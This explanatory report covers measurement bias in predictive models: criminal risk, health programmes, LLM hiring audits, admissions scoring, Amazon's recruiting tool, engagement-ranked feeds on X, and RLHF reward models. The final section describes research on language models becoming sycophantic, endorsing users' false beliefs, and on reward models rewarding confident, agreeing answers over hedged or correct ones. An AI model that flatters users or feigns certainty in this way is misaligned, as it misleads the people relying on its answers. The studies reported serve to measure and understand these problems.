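Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicted re-arrest from a person's age and number of past arrests. The complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests. Nobody knows which of these people committed another crime, so the researchers simulated it. They assumed that

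log-odds of reoffending = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × Z,

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and tried values of ρ from −2 to 2. The simple model was better at identifying the simulated reoffenders when ρ was negative, and the complex model was better when ρ was well above zero.

Whether a court should use location depends on ρ, which no one can determine from arrest records. Any decision to use or exclude location therefore relies on an assumption about crime, even if the developer never states one.

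The evidence from health care is stronger because the researchers could observe something close to the construct. They went back to the hospital programme that selected patients by predicted spending, and worked with a synthetic version of its data that the original researchers had released. Both of their models predicted future spending. The complex model used 150 predictors covering current health, past spending and demographics, and the simple one used only the 128 about current health. The researchers then checked how many of each model's highest-ranked patients had at least three chronic illnesses the following year.

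At every programme size, the simple model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients. The complex model's 22 extra predictors helped it identify people with higher future costs, who were disproportionately White. One of those predictors was race, which the commercial software had left out, so the comparison does not show how much of the harm came from past spending alone. Still, the simple model did better with the same flawed label, so a developer could have built it without access to a better one.

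Mikhaeil and colleagues found the same problem in a national health survey that recorded both people's diabetes diagnoses, a proxy for having the disease, and their blood sugar, a good measure of it. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. When the researchers trained a model on diagnoses, adding insurance status made its predictions of actual diabetes worse, because the model mistook some of the missed cases among uninsured people for lower risk.

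Leaving out insurance status did not fully solve the problem, because the simpler model also underestimated diabetes risk. In a simulation of the arrest example, Mikhaeil and colleagues found that the simple model's errors were still correlated with the level of policing. Location still has an influence after it is removed from the model because past arrests carry some information about where a person lives.

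### The correspondence test

Many models use text or hundreds of features, and nobody can tell from a list of weights whether such a model relies on gender or race. Researchers can find out by changing only the inputs that indicate gender or race and comparing the outputs. This method is called a correspondence test or an audit study.

Social scientists developed the method to study people. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers, giving each one a name that sounded either White or African American. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews.

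For a model h that gives each application X a score, let T(X, m) be a version of the application that appears to come from a man and T(X, f) a version that appears to come from a woman. The model's bias in the test is

bias(h) = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))],

the average number of points an applicant gains by appearing male.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in Texas. The share who scored above a given cut-off sometimes differed between groups, but this might have reflected their qualifications. To isolate the effect of race and gender, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and gave them to eight language models. The models generally rated the female versions moderately higher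 than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones.

The result of such a test can depend on the task as well as the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White names for an interview 2.12 percentage points more often and also favoured men, though GPT-3.5 had favoured women and minority candidates in the Texas applications. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine of them favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Since all these models learned from human-written text, the direction of a model's bias is hard to guess from its training data alone.

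Passing the test gives limited assurance. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a model that deletes names and pronouns before scoring an application will pass any test that changes only names and pronouns. It may still penalise something more common in one group, such as a career break. The test also doesn't measure whether the scores are right, because a model that gave everyone a random score would pass.

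### How a model inherits bias from admissions scores

A correspondence test can also show how much of the bias in a set of labels ends up in the model. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied this with 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most receiving between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then added a known bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each, plus some random noise. This added a gap of 2b points to the labels that was unrelated to merit.

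The model never received the applicant's gender. Its main inputs were text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's content. The researchers used OpenAI software to turn each applicant's résumé, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts into about 1,000 numbers, and trained a form of linear regression to predict the biased scores.

A short calculation shows how the bias gets through. Let π be the share of men among applicants with a given set of features. Men's labels are b too high on average and women's are b too low, so the average error for those features is

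b × π − b × (1 − π) = 2bπ − b.

This is the error term E[Y' − Y|X] from the start of the report, and it rises with π. A model that fits the labels well will therefore give higher scores to applications that look as if they came from men. In a correspondence test, its bias will be

bias with biased labels = bias with true labels + 2b × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))].

The last factor is the average change in π when the gender on an application changes from female to male. If the features contain no information about gender, the factor is 0 and the model reproduces none of the bias in this test. If they reveal gender perfectly, it is 1 and the model reproduces the whole gap. The formula assumes that the error in the labels depends only on gender.

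Isley and colleagues measured the factor by using language models to change names, pronouns, titles and other signs of gender throughout the applications, and found that it was 0.91. A separate model could also predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%, so leaving the gender column out of the data had done almost nothing to hide it.

The researchers then supposed that the programme admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b increased, the share of women admitted fell steeply, and at b = 2.5 it was effectively zero. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because the model was replacing better-qualified women with less-qualified men. At b = 2.5, the formula would give an applicant almost four extra points for appearing male.

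A gap of five points between equally good men and women is extreme on a scale where most scores lie within seven points of each other, and an admissions office would probably notice it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how bias passes into a model than of how large it usually is. The formula still held when the researchers switched to open-source software to produce the embeddings. The factor was 0.67 instead of 0.91, and the model's bias grew more slowly, as predicted. The problem also extends beyond gender, since a model could predict from the embeddings whether an applicant was White with an AUC of 91.9%.

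After the researchers replaced names and pronouns with neutral terms, a model could still predict applicants' gender with an AUC of 81.3%. A model trained on these edited applications would pass the correspondence test, because the editing makes the male and female versions of an application identical. But it could still learn the bias in the labels through the remaining differences in how men and women wrote, what they had studied and how others described them.

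### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known case of a model penalising signs of gender is a hiring tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Reuters broke the story, relying on five people familiar with the project, and Arab News carried its account in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models used about 50,000 terms from these résumés and gave candidates one to five stars.

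By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills common among applicants, such as writing particular kinds of code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

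Accounts differ on whether the tool affected anyone. The people who spoke to Reuters said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, according to The Week's *Amazon axes ‘sexist’ AI recruiting tool*.

People usually blame the training data, either because the company's past decisions had been unfair to women or because most of the résumés came from men. The small number of women isn't enough to explain the result. If the models predicted who had been hired, and women had been hired as often as men with similar résumés, there would have been no reason for the word "women's" to get a negative weight, however rare it was. The labels must have differed in some way, but Isley and colleagues point out that the difference could come from omitted variables instead of bias.

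Suppose that Amazon's reviewers had rated every past applicant fairly, and had given one extra point for experience of running large computer systems. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women had this experience, but the terms the model used did not capture it. Men would then average 0.2 points more than women with otherwise identical résumés. A regression would reproduce that difference by putting a negative weight on words that suggest the applicant is a woman. Even though the ratings were fair, a woman who had the experience would lose points because other women lacked it.

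For linear models, Isley and colleagues express this with another formula:

bias(h) = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₖwₖ,

where s is the average change in each feature when the application switches from female to male, and w is the feature's weight. A model is biased in the test whenever the features that change have weights that do not cancel out. The formula makes no reference to how they got those weights, so the test result alone cannot distinguish biased labels from missing information.

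The admissions data contain a likely example. Isley and colleagues trained their model on the original scores, with no bias added, and it scored the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version on average (with a margin of 0.56). The bias almost disappeared when they gave the model a broader set of features, including details of past academic performance that the embeddings had captured poorly. This suggests that the model had been using gender as a clue to information it lacked, and that the admissions officers had probably not been marking men down.

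Amazon could have run a similar check by adding better measures of skill and seeing whether the penalty shrank. A smaller penalty would have meant that missing information was at least part of the cause. If the penalty remained after the models had every relevant fact about the candidates, biased labels would be the more likely explanation. Nobody outside the company can run this check, so the cause remains unclear from the published accounts. The tool often recommended unqualified people, which suggests that the terms it used were poor measures of ability. The models could therefore have used gender as a substitute, but the labels may also have been biased.

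The cause also affects what happens when a developer deletes the offending features. If past reviewers had been unfair to women, removing the word "women's" could make the predictions of ability more accurate, as leaving out policing did in the arrest example. If information was missing, removing the word could make the predictions less accurate, as leaving out the school rating did in the college example. It would still stop the model from penalising the word.

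Amazon edited its programs to ignore the terms it had found, but the people who spoke to Reuters said this was no guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that in regression, when two irrelevant features are positively correlated, removing one can increase the weight on the other. In its example, the weight on the remaining feature rises from two thirds to 1. Amazon's models used 50,000 terms, and any remaining terms that were more common on women's résumés could have taken on part of the weight from the ones Amazon removed.

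## How recommender systems mistake clicks for preferences

Most recommender systems, the software that picks posts, videos and products for each user, learn from behaviour that nobody meant as a judgement, unlike an admissions officer's score for an application. Few people rate what they watch, but any app can log what they click, how long they stay and what they buy. *BPR* (2012), which describes a widely used way to train recommenders, points out that platforms can track this behaviour automatically, so users never have to say what they like.

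The construct here is what a person wants to see, and the label is an action such as a click or a reply. The label can be wrong in two ways, and a platform can fix either error and still have the other. People sometimes click on things they would rather not have seen, which is an error of definition because the click doesn't mean what the platform assumes. People also fail to click on things they would have loved because the app never showed them, which is an error of collection.

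### From a click to the next feed

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because its code is public. X released the code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and updated it in May. According to X's documentation (2026), the system first looks up what the user recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with.

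Next, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post. These include liking, replying, reposting, lingering and blocking the author. The system combines the estimates into a score:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(reply) + w₃ × Pr(repost) + …

The weights are positive for actions such as liking and negative for actions such as blocking or reporting. After some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. It then logs what the user does next, and the cycle repeats.

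X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", so the feed's estimate of what is relevant comes almost entirely from behaviour. But someone still has to choose how much weight each predicted action gets in the ranking, because logs of how often people reply to posts don't show how strongly a reply indicates that they want to see more. If the weights are chosen badly, the ranking will be wrong even when every predicted probability is right.

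### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how far engagement departs from what users want. The researchers audited Twitter in February 2023 and published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The 806 participants, all in the United States, installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each participant followed.

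Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, saying what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side. The chronological feed already reflects a user's choice of whom to follow, so comparison with it isolates what the ranking adds.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed vary.

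| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
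| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

According to an earlier version of the article, 62% of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Tweets hostile to the other side made up 46% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 38% in the chronological feed.

Twitter's experiments found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. But study participants said they wanted the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more than the latest tweets from people they followed, and they wanted its political tweets less. Engagement therefore seems to be a weak proxy for preference in general and a misleading one for political tweets.

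The audit has some limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one at a time, which differs from scrolling past them. The study also covered only one period, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. But the results were similar when a language model labeled the tweets for emotion and hostility, so they don't depend entirely on how participants read the tweets.

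A bias towards angry posts can also favour particular people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data by account and found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the ranking than others. The advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account, and its verification status. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a ranking can favour one political side without using anyone's politics as a feature.

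### When a reply means disagreement

Some kinds of engagement may be worse proxies for preferences than others. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a standard list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. They measured each participant's values with a questionnaire and used a language model trained on human labels to identify the values that posts expressed.

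The researchers then measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed. They calculated how closely these matched each participant's own ranking of values, using a correlation from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). They did the same for the posts participants engaged with over the next 24 hours.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
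|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the user follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the feed tended to amplify posts that didn't. In a replication, the figure for amplified posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

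In the study, users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that users engage more with content they disagree with. Replies were the exception, presumably because people often reply to argue. They made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

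Suppose a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, counting a like as 1 and a reply as 27. A user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For a politician's infuriating post, both chances are 1%. The photo scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154 and the politician's post scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28. The feed ranks the politician's post first, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo as the post. If the user then writes an angry reply, the system will predict more replies to such posts and show more of them.

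Epstein and colleagues think this loop could explain their results, but they did not test it. The evidence on personal engagement is also thin, consisting of 961 actions by 149 people, of which only about 65 would be replies. They also discuss an alternative explanation, that posts expressing Republican values attract more engagement across the platform, which would affect everyone's feed whether or not they argue with strangers.

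Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support for the loop in a post responding to the study, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that the model's reply predictions had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. The month before, X had multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The article gives no data for this claim. If he is right, X improved the feed by changing how it interpreted replies, since a reply to a friend is more likely to be friendly, without predicting replies any more accurately.

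### Is behaviour more honest than a survey?

Platforms can defend engagement data by pointing out that people don't always answer surveys truthfully. Someone may claim to want serious journalism because it sounds good, then spend the evening reading celebrity gossip. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences (what people do) more than stated preferences (what they say they want). Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not predict behaviour, and that participants may give the answers they think researchers want.

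But even a sincere click records only a decision to open something. A reader who clicks on a headline hasn't yet read the article, so the click can't reflect their opinion of it. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) found that the difference matters a good deal. The researchers asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained a model to predict each answer, then used the models to recommend articles in an experiment with 6,488 new participants. The table covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models would have picked different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings from 1 to 7.

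| Outcome | Article the person would actually want | Article the person would ideally want |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The model that won more clicks also recommended articles that people enjoyed more, so clicks did reflect enjoyment, though not whether people thought an article was good for them. Whether a recommender should be designed to recommend what people enjoy or what they think is good for them depends on its purpose. The word "ideally" may also have prompted people to give respectable answers, and those people may then have felt obliged to say their time was well spent. The experiment can't rule this out, because every outcome except the choice of article was a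 survey answer.

The Twitter audit is a better test of whether people give flattering answers. Milli and colleagues built a new feed for each participant from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had seen. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new feed was also less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents.

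Participants did not claim to welcome opposing views or to dislike all attacks equally, as they probably would have if they had been trying to look good. This suggests that their answers were fairly frank. But a platform that followed those answers might show people mostly what they already agree with. Twitter's engagement-ranked feed, by contrast, contained a slightly larger share of political tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did (16% compared with 11%).

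More accurate measurement of preferences would not remove this drawback, because it comes from giving people what they want. But it may be smaller in practice than in the audit. Each new feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so few of them may have been polite tweets from the other side. Participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", which left many ties. When the researchers broke those ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

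Another approach is to ask users about their general values instead of about each post. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people set weights for the values they wanted their feed to reflect, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. The resulting feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. Value-based feeds could become one-sided too, a risk Epstein described to 404 Media as "very scary".

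### Items that users never had a chance to click

Even if users clicked only on items they liked, click logs would be a biased record of their preferences, because people can click only on what they see. *Advances in Collaborative Filtering and Ranking* (2020) warns that the items with feedback may not be representative of those without it. A missing click can mean that the user saw the item and wasn't interested, or that the user never saw it. Common training methods teach a model to score the items a user clicked above the ones they didn't, so unless the developer corrects for which items were shown, the model treats unseen items as if the user had rejected them.

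Part of the problem is position bias. People look at the top of a list more often than the bottom, so an item's clicks depend on where it appears:

Pr(click) = Pr(user looks at that position) × Pr(click if the user looks).

Suppose 90% of users look at the first article in a list and 30% look at the tenth. Of those who look at each article, 20% click on the first and 40% on the tenth. Out of 1,000 users, 180 will click on the first article and 120 on the tenth, so the less appealing article gets more clicks. A model that learns from these clicks will keep the first article at the top.

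Search engines have the same problem. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims used search logs to infer which results people preferred to others, and checked these comparisons against explicit judgements of relevance. They also used the fact that people often rephrase a search when they don't find what they need. If someone clicks on a page after rephrasing, that suggests the page would have suited the original search too, even if it wasn't among the original results. The rankings they learned this way beat both a fixed ranking and one that ignored sequences of rephrased searches.

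Popularity bias arises when items that already have many clicks are shown more often and so collect still more. Predictive policing has the same loop, with recorded crimes in place of clicks. A video that happens to do well in its first hour can stay ahead of an equally good one for a long time. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) cites earlier work showing that engagement data favour popular items and often miss a user's less obvious interests. The effect is worst for people with unusual tastes, since few others have clicked on what they would like.

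Attention can also concentrate for reasons other than popularity bias. In a politically balanced subset of 376 participants in the Twitter audit, Efstratiou and colleagues found Musk's posts in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. But *The New York Times*, the Associated Press and CNN were among the most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds and dropped out of the top ten in the ranked feeds. They should have stayed in the top ten if the ranking simply favored accounts with large followings.

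### Correcting for what users saw

Inverse-propensity weighting is the standard correction for unequal display. It gives each click more weight the less likely the user was to see the item. Let p be the chance that a user sees an item, and let R = 1 if the user would click on seeing it and R = 0 otherwise. If C = 1 for a click and 0 for no click, then on average

E[C] = p × R, and therefore E[C/p] = R.

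In other words, dividing each click by the chance of display recovers what would have happened if everyone had seen the item.

Suppose a platform has 100 users and two films, each of which half the users like. It shows film A to 90 users and film B to 10, chosen at random, and everyone who sees a film they like clicks on it.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of display | 90% | 10% |
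| Average number of clicks | 45 | 5 |
| Clicks divided by chance of display | 50 | 50 |

Without the correction, film A looks nine times as popular as film B. With it, the two come out equal, as they should.

The correction is right on average, but it can be very noisy. Each click on film B stands for ten users, so one or two clicks more or fewer change the estimate a lot. The estimate would typically be off by about 2 users for film A and about 21 for film B. If the platform showed a film to only 1% of users, the typical error would be about 70, which is more than the number of users who like it. Developers often cap the largest weights to reduce this noise, but the cap brings back some of the original bias.

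The method can't work for a film the platform never shows, because the film has no clicks to reweight and its chance of display is zero. This problem is common. A feed that always sorts by score and shows the top posts, as X's does according to its code, gives each post a chance of either 1 or 0 for a given user at a given moment. To learn about the rest, a platform has to show some items at random, much as the IRS audits some returns at random. Users then get some recommendations that the system predicts they will dislike.

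The platform must also know how likely users were to see each item. It knows which items it sent to a phone, but not whether the user looked at the fifth one down. If it assumed that 20% of users had seen film B when only 10% had, it would estimate that 25 people liked the film instead of 50. It can estimate how often users look at each position by swapping items between positions at random and comparing the clicks.

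A subtler mistake is to use the same average chance of display for every user when the system picks viewers by their tastes. Suppose the recommender shows film B to ten of its 100 users because it predicts they will like it, and all ten click. Dividing the ten clicks by the average 10% chance of display gives an estimate that all 100 users like the film. The calculation should use each user's own chance of display, which may have been zero for the 90 users who weren't shown the film.

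Even a perfect correction gives only the number of clicks an item would have received if the platform had shown it to everyone. If film B were an infuriating political video, inverse-propensity weighting would correctly estimate how many people would click on it, but the platform still wouldn't know how many wanted to watch it.

### Training on survey answers

Platforms can correct errors of definition directly by asking users what they prefer. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already used predicted survey answers in their rankings, although engagement still dominated. In 2026, companies published more detailed accounts of how they use these predictions and what the effects are.

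Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules inferred from behaviour that a video matched a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers from the main system's existing predictions and some new features. This raised agreement to 63.2% and the share of matching videos that the system recognised from 45.4% to 66.1%.

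The main difficulty with surveys is that they yield few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of the questionnaires get a click, which means fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. If a developer mixed these answers with data on clicks and watch time, the other data would outweigh them. The Kuaishou team therefore used a separate part of the model for the survey answers. They also trained the main ranking on pairs of videos, so that it scores videos that satisfied users above videos that didn't.

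Survey answers are still proxies, as are the thumbs-up ratings people give chatbots, and the choice of question matters. Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries. One asked whether a video matched the user's interests, one whether it was worth their time, and one how likely they were to return for more posts like it. A model that used only behaviour and background data was 78% accurate at predicting whether a user would come back the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83%, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

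A single answer improved on a model that already had 28 days of engagement history, which is good evidence that stated preferences can help predict behaviour. But the question that did best was the one closest to the company's goal of bringing people back. People may expect to return to videos they consider a waste of time. A platform that trains on this answer will correct some errors in its engagement data but will not necessarily get closer to what users value.

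Surveys also have collection errors. People who answer may differ from people who don't, so both Meta teams gave more weight to responses from the kinds of users who rarely respond. Bakhshi and colleagues used a form of propensity weighting based on the chance of answering rather than the chance of display. They also showed the survey after videos that users had skipped. Kuaishou asks only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it collects little feedback on videos that people disliked immediately. None of these surveys can cover videos that the ranking never showed.

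All three teams tested their systems by comparing users who got the new ranking with users who kept the old one.

| Platform | Question used in training | Change in users' feedback | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels (Meta) | Does the video match your interests? | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Unnamed platform (Bakhshi and colleagues) | Will you return for more posts like this? | "Not interested" clicks −2.6%, reported content −1.36% | Sessions per user +0.03%, likes +0.17% |
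| Kuaishou, two parts of the service | Are you satisfied with this video? | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |

Users' feedback improved in every test, though mostly by small amounts. Engagement also rose, whereas Khambatta and colleagues found that recommending what people ideally wanted reduced clicks. One likely reason for the difference is that the platforms made much smaller changes. Meta, for example, gives a "modest boost" to videos that it predicts will match a user's interests and leaves the rest of the ranking in place. Companies that earn money from advertising also have little reason to launch or publicise a change that reduces engagement.

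The tests therefore show that survey answers can improve a ranking that still relies mainly on engagement, but they give little indication of how users would respond to a feed based mainly on what they say they want. The tests were also too short to detect effects on habits that take months to form. Kuaishou's lasted 7 days, and the one by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted 14.

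## How biased ratings and text skew language models' advice

People now ask chatbots many questions that they might once have asked a search engine, a doctor or a friend. The language model behind a chatbot learns from text and ratings, and measurement bias can enter through either.

Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The label is the word that somebody wrote, so the model learns to predict what people would probably write, which may differ from what is true. For example, newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, so the share of flights that crash in news stories is a poor guide to the actual share.

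Developers then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. They want answers that are true and useful, but the label is a rater's approval. Ratings can go wrong in the same ways as other human labels, and raters may also approve of an answer because it is long, confident or flattering.

### How ratings become a reward

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Under the most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model,

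Pr(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. A gap of 0.41 means the higher-scoring answer wins 60% of the time, and a gap of 2.2 means it wins 90% of the time.

The scores reflect whatever influences the raters. Suppose raters choose as if each answer were worth q + b × t, where q is its quality, t is some other trait, such as length, and b is how much they like that trait. With enough comparisons, the fitted reward is

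r = q + b × t,

apart from a constant that makes no difference. This is the true value plus a systematic error, as in the example of spending and illness. Random slips by raters shrink the differences between scores but don't favour any trait.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, while keeping it fairly close to the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what this does to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. In an idealised version of the training,

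chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × r),

where β is how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, so its reward is 0.41 higher than the correction's. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

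| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A slight preference among raters can therefore become the model's normal behaviour. This happens only if the original model gives both kinds of answer, because this training can't amplify an answer that never occurs.

Training can initially favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Under weak training, the effect depends on the average gap in reward, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer agreement 55% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The nine mild preferences each add 0.20 to the total reward gap and the tenth subtracts 2.94,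 so the average gap is −0.11 and training will initially favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest.

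On most questions, then, the reward was higher for truthful answers. Ratings are useful on average, which is why developers use them, but their errors are concentrated on questions where the user already believes something false and most needs correcting.

It is less clear why raters favour agreement. They may choose the reply that seems kinder to the user, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second problem should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions, as chatbot users do when they rate their conversations, but they did not test this.

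### Length, confidence and agreement

Length is one of the best-documented traits that raters favour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the ratings, and that controlling for length substantially changes which models rank highest. But a longer answer is sometimes better. In one study the paper cites, methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made the reward model less accurate at predicting preferences, and more than doubled its failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

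According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues add that this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Newer reward models still have biases, though not always the same ones as older models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led a standard benchmark. To test for length bias, the researchers used school maths problems and paired a wrong answer with either a short correct answer of about 170 words or a padded one of about 480. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model picked it much more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, sometimes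 preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently went too far.

All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Training a language model on such rewards encourages it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

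To test whether a reward model favors agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions it got right when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user to each question.

| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Sided with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
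| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

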